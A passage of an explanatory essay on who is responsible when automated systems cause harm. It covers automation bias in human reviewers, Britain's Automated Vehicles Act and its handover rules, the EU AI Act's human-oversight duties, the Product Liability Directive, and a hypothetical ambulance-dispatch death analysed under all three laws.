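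These studies link the diffusion of responsibility before an accident to accountability afterwards. A person who expects to answer for a decision may check it more carefully, so an accountability gap can leave one accident unresolved and contribute to the next. But the expectation has to come before the decision, so punishing one operator years later, without having told anyone what to check, reproduces little of what the experimenters did.

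### From students to professionals

Most participants in the inspection experiments were students who had practised for minutes, and trained staff could be either more or less careful than they were. Professionals know what a fault looks like, can lose their licence and may care about the patients or passengers. But they also do the same task for years, often with a machine that is almost never wrong. People miss rare targets more often, and about a quarter of the pictures in Cymek and colleagues' experiment contained a defect, while breast-cancer screening finds three to five cancers per 1,000 cases. The students also knew they were being studied, which probably kept them more alert than an ordinary shift would. IFLScience's *Humans turn to social loafing when robots help with tasks* reports that Cymek wants to repeat the work with skilled staff who routinely use robots.

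The evidence from professionals is thinner, but it suggests that expertise gives only partial protection. *Lean back or lean in?* cites a study of experienced pilots, most of whom looked at the autopilot's mode display but didn't notice that the mode was wrong for the situation. Something similar seems to have happened to the student inspectors. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier and colleagues tested professional pilots in a simulator. Telling the pilots that they would be accountable made no clear difference, though it did for the students two years later. However, pilots who already felt personally accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. A warning from management may therefore add little to a professional's existing sense of duty, or fail to replace it where it is missing.

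Hospitals offer the best comparison for laboratory studies of double checks. Cymek reports that some studies of mammography found a small advantage when two radiologists read the same images, others found none, and one found that the extra false alarms outweighed the additional cancers detected. A second radiologist who did not know the first one's diagnosis found slightly more cancers and raised slightly more false alarms, which is similar to the laboratory results. But these studies did not record how much effort each radiologist made, so they can't show whether any of them made less effort because the task was shared.

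The blame experiments have a different weakness, which is that participants only read a paragraph and move a slider. They don't argue with colleagues or hear from lawyers, and their ratings have no consequences for anyone. The experiments are better evidence for how the public reacts to a news report than for how a court will rule.

Airport scanners insert false images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage, which lets supervisors see whether screeners notice them. An insurer, an army or a software company could test its reviewers in the same way by planting known errors among a machine's recommendations, provided that someone removes the errors before they take effect. The share of errors caught would show whether reviewers were really checking the recommendations, which neither a signature nor the time spent on a file can show.

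## Laws that name who is responsible

American law did not make clear who was responsible for a car that a computer drove and a person supervised, and after the crash in Tempe prosecutors charged only the person. Lawmakers in Britain and the European Union have since tried to settle such questions in advance. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes one named company responsible for how each self-driving car drives. The EU's AI Act divides duties among the organisations that develop, supply and use an AI system. The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets victims claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless.

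### One company for each car

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the British transport secretary can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. A car travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that needs someone to watch the road can't qualify, even if it does all the steering. Neither Uber's test car nor McGee's Tesla would have qualified, and their drivers would have remained responsible in the ordinary way.

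A public register will name an "authorised self-driving entity", normally a company, for every authorised car. The entity must have a good reputation, enough money and the necessary competence, and must ensure that the car keeps meeting the standard. If the car breaks a traffic rule, the government can order the entity to prevent a repetition and to compensate other road users. It can also suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

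These are regulatory measures, not convictions for dangerous driving. The company's main criminal risk is giving the government false safety information or withholding information it had to provide, which is an offence unless it took all reasonable precautions. A senior manager who agrees to this commits the same offence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 if the missing information would have revealed a danger that then killed or seriously injured someone. No manager stood trial over flight 447, but a British court could imprison one in a comparable case.

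When nobody sits in the driving seat, as in a driverless taxi, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the journey. The Act limits how far the operator and the company behind the car can blame each other, because the company avoids an order over a traffic offence only if the operator's failure was the whole cause.

The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that, under a 2018 law, the insurer first pays people hurt by a car that was driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer.

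### Ten seconds to take over

While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is its "user-in-charge". Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), protects this person from prosecution for how the car drives. The user-in-charge may look away from the road and watch the built-in screen, but must stay awake, sober and in the seat. The protection doesn't cover unpaid tolls, bad parking, or tampering with the car so that it drives itself where it shouldn't.

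It also ends some time after a "transition demand", the car's request that the person take over. The government must set rules so that any lawful user can notice the demand and has enough time to respond. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime, sound another alert when the time runs out, and deal safely with a user who does nothing. The Act doesn't specify how long the user gets. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires at least ten seconds, and many countries treat that as a benchmark.

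Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that a duty attached to a role should be achievable with the abilities and support the person has. They give instant takeover of an automated vehicle as an example of an unrealistic duty. The alert in Vasquez's car came too late for any takeover.

Suppose a woman is watching a film while her car drives itself along a motorway at 70 mph. It approaches roadworks where it isn't authorised to drive itself, and gives her ten seconds to take over. In that time it will travel about 313 metres. Each row below describes a different way the handover could go wrong.

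| Seconds after the demand | What happens | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | She is still looking for her glasses when the car drifts out of its lane and hits a motorcyclist | The company |
| 7 | She takes the wheel and brakes, but the car had been following a lorry too closely and she can't avoid it | The company, if she drove as well as a careful and competent driver could have |
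| 7 | She takes the wheel and carelessly swerves into another car | She does |
| 12 | She has ignored both alerts, and the car hits a barrier although it responds to her silence as the rules require | She does |
| 12 | She has ignored both alerts, and the car speeds on into the roadworks instead of stopping safely | The company |

In court, the woman would need the car's records to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that her ten seconds had not run out. The Law Commissions, whose review led to the Act, recommended that cars store the time of every demand and every collision. If she relied on the car's failure to stop safely, she would only have to produce enough evidence to raise the point, and the prosecution would have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

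This is a fair way to divide blame, but it does less to reduce the danger. Bainbridge's ironies apply to the woman as much as to a pilot. Ten seconds may be enough time to grip the wheel but not to understand the traffic. The rules also work best when the car can detect the problem in advance. After a sudden sensor failure like the one on flight 447, the car might be unable to keep driving safely while its user gets ready to take over.

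### What has taken effect in Britain

The protections for users-in-charge don't help anyone yet, because no car can be authorised until the government publishes a statement of safety principles and both Houses of Parliament approve it. The government's consultation on a draft, *Automated vehicles* (2026), ran until 9 September 2026. The draft requires cars to drive as well as "careful and competent" humans, a higher standard than the average driver meets, and leaves the safety of handovers to later rules. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects the Act to be fully in operation in the second half of 2027.

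Permits for automated passenger services have been available since 15 May 2026. Uber and the British company Wayve started a paid service in London on 3 September without one. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that they chose an ordinary private hire licence, which requires a driver who remains legally responsible for the whole journey. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) noted that no European city had a fully driverless passenger service.

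From 7 January 2027, companies may not use words such as "self-driving" or "driverless" to market cars that are not officially recognised as self-driving, as Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) explains. "Autopilot", the name at issue in the Key Largo trial, is not one of the restricted words. A separate offence in the Act covers any marketing likely to convince buyers that an ordinary car can safely drive itself.

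### Duties along a chain

The EU's AI Act covers many kinds of software and assigns duties by role. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" is an organisation or professional that uses the system. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or rank emergency calls.

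Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. Cymek's review of double checks supports requiring the two people to work separately.

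Article 26 covers deployers. They must follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend use of the system if they have reason to think it is dangerous. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employee who risks dismissal for disagreeing with an algorithm, as naviHealth's coordinators allegedly did, hardly has the necessary authority, despite having the formal power to overrule it.

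Under Article 25, a hospital that buys a general-purpose chatbot and uses it to decide which emergency patients to treat first becomes the system's provider. It takes on all of a provider's duties because it has given the system a high-risk purpose. The original supplier must give the hospital information and technical access unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Companies that supply parts for a high-risk system must agree in writing with its provider on what information they will share. These rules should prevent a system from being left without a provider, but a hospital could easily become the provider without noticing.

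The EU has postponed all of these duties. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved their start for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, The National Law Review reports. The duties for AI built into products such as medical devices now start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

Much of what went wrong in the earlier cases would fall outside these articles even after those dates. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes systems used only for military purposes and leaves AI in cars and aircraft almost entirely to other EU safety laws. Robodebt would probably not count as AI, because the definition covers only systems that infer how to produce their output.

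### Can people do what oversight laws require?

Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some prohibited fully automated decisions, some required that staff be free to overrule the software, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. Green objected that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, since they are poor at telling good advice from bad and often overrule an algorithm when it is right. He also argued that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. A government can adopt a doubtful algorithm on the grounds that a person will catch its mistakes, and then blame that person for missing them.

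He proposed that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it before the agency adopted it.

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it already puts most of the burden on organisations. Providers must manage risks, check their data and meet accuracy standards even when a person oversees the system. Overseers can also be useful without being perfect, as the circuit-board experiment by Cymek and colleagues showed.

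The reply answers only part of Green's objection. Article 14 requires that overseers be *able* to catch errors, but nobody has to measure how many they do catch. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, describes how this can leave operators formally responsible but with no real chance to object, as organisations turn a principle such as human control into logs and confirmation prompts. The EU could add Green's demand for evidence to the Act without giving up human oversight, by requiring deployers to test their staff with planted errors, as airports do, and to report the results.

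### Compensation without blame

A company that breaches these articles can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, but the money doesn't go to victims. They have to rely on other laws, including the new Product Liability Directive (EUR-Lex, *Directive 2024/2853*, 2024). It replaces a 1985 directive but keeps the principle of liability without fault, on which the Key Largo plaintiffs also relied. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

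The main change is that software now clearly counts as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or on its own. After the sale, the manufacturer can still be liable for a faulty update or for failing to supply a security update that the product needed. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to learn after the sale affects its safety, so a manufacturer can't escape liability with Matthias's argument about unpredictable machines.

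If several companies are liable for the same harm, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and that company can try to recover a share from the others. Only the victim's own fault can reduce what a manufacturer owes, even if someone else's carelessness contributed to the accident. Under such a rule, the driver's share of the fault in the Key Largo crash would not have reduced what Tesla owed the victims.

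Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This can be very hard with complex software, so the directive helps in three ways:

- A victim with a plausible case can get a court order for relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
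- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It excludes property used only for work, free software developed outside any business, and purely financial losses. Discrimination and breaches of privacy don't count as damage on their own. Someone who loses a job or a benefit because of faulty software would therefore get no compensation under it. Its rules apply to those who make, modify or sell products, but not to an organisation that only uses one badly.

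Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date. If a country is late, victims there can't sue a private company directly under the directive, because directives bind governments. Their courts would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

### The proposal the Commission withdrew

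In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have applied to users of AI as well as makers, and to any damage that national law compensates, including discrimination. A victim would have had to show that a company had broken a duty, such as the duty to monitor a high-risk system, and that the system's output had caused the harm. The court would then have presumed that the breach influenced the output if this was probable.

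The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement between the member states and the European Parliament. Several governments and much of the industry thought the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive were enough. Axel Voss, the member of parliament responsible for the proposal, objected that victims would now face different rules in each country.

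The withdrawn directive would have helped less in cases involving human oversight than its name suggests. Its preamble excluded harm caused by a person who acted after considering an AI system's advice, on the grounds that such harm can be traced to the person. That exclusion would have covered most disputes about advisory software, including ones like the nH Predict case.

### One death under three laws

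Suppose that in 2029 a woman in an EU country calls an ambulance because of nausea and back pain. She is having a heart attack. The ambulance service uses new software to rank calls by urgency, and a dispatcher can change the ranking. The software gives her a low priority, the dispatcher accepts it within seconds, and the ambulance arrives 50 minutes later, after she has died. Tests by the maker had shown that the software often underrated heart attacks in women, but the maker's instructions didn't mention this. The service had also halved the number of dispatchers, which left each of them about 20 seconds per call.

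Britain's Act covers only vehicles, so the second column assumes that a similar law covers dispatch software and that the government had authorised this software under that law to rank calls without anyone watching.

| | A law like Britain's | AI Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Answers for the ranking, and its managers may face prison if they hid the test results from the government | May be fined for leaving out a known weakness | Owes full compensation if the software was defective and this caused the death |
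| Ambulance service | Answers for its own failures as operator | Probably broke its duty to support the dispatcher; some countries may not fine public bodies | Owes nothing, unless it had substantially modified the software |
| Dispatcher | Has protection, unless the software had asked her to decide and given her enough time | Has no duties of her own | Owes nothing |

The dispatcher's protection depends on the software's authorisation. If the software had needed someone to check its rankings, it could not have been authorised, and she would have been responsible for every call, like the drivers of Wayve's cars in London.

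Under the directive, the woman's family could ask a court to order the maker to hand over its test results. The results would show that a defect was likely, and a delayed ambulance is the sort of harm one would expect from it. The maker could still win by proving that she would have died even with a prompt response. If it lost, it could not reduce the payment by blaming the dispatcher or the staff cuts. The family might also sue the ambulance service for negligence under national law, but the directive would not help them prove that case.

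Of the three laws, the AI Act deals most with diffusion before the event. It would have required the maker to disclose the weakness and the service to give its dispatcher enough support before anyone called. But it also lets the maker rely on the dispatcher to catch errors, the service rely on the maker's design, and the dispatcher rely on both. The British model avoids this by making one company responsible for the decision and not expecting an idle person to watch the machine. It deals with diffusion both before and after the event, but only where the machine is good enough to work unsupervised, and few of the systems people now supervise have been shown to be that good.

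The Product Liability Directive directly addresses diffusion of responsibility only after harm has occurred, and only for compensation. Because the maker may have to pay, it has a reason to find defects early, but the directive gives no such reason to the ambulance service, which decided how many calls each dispatcher had to handle.
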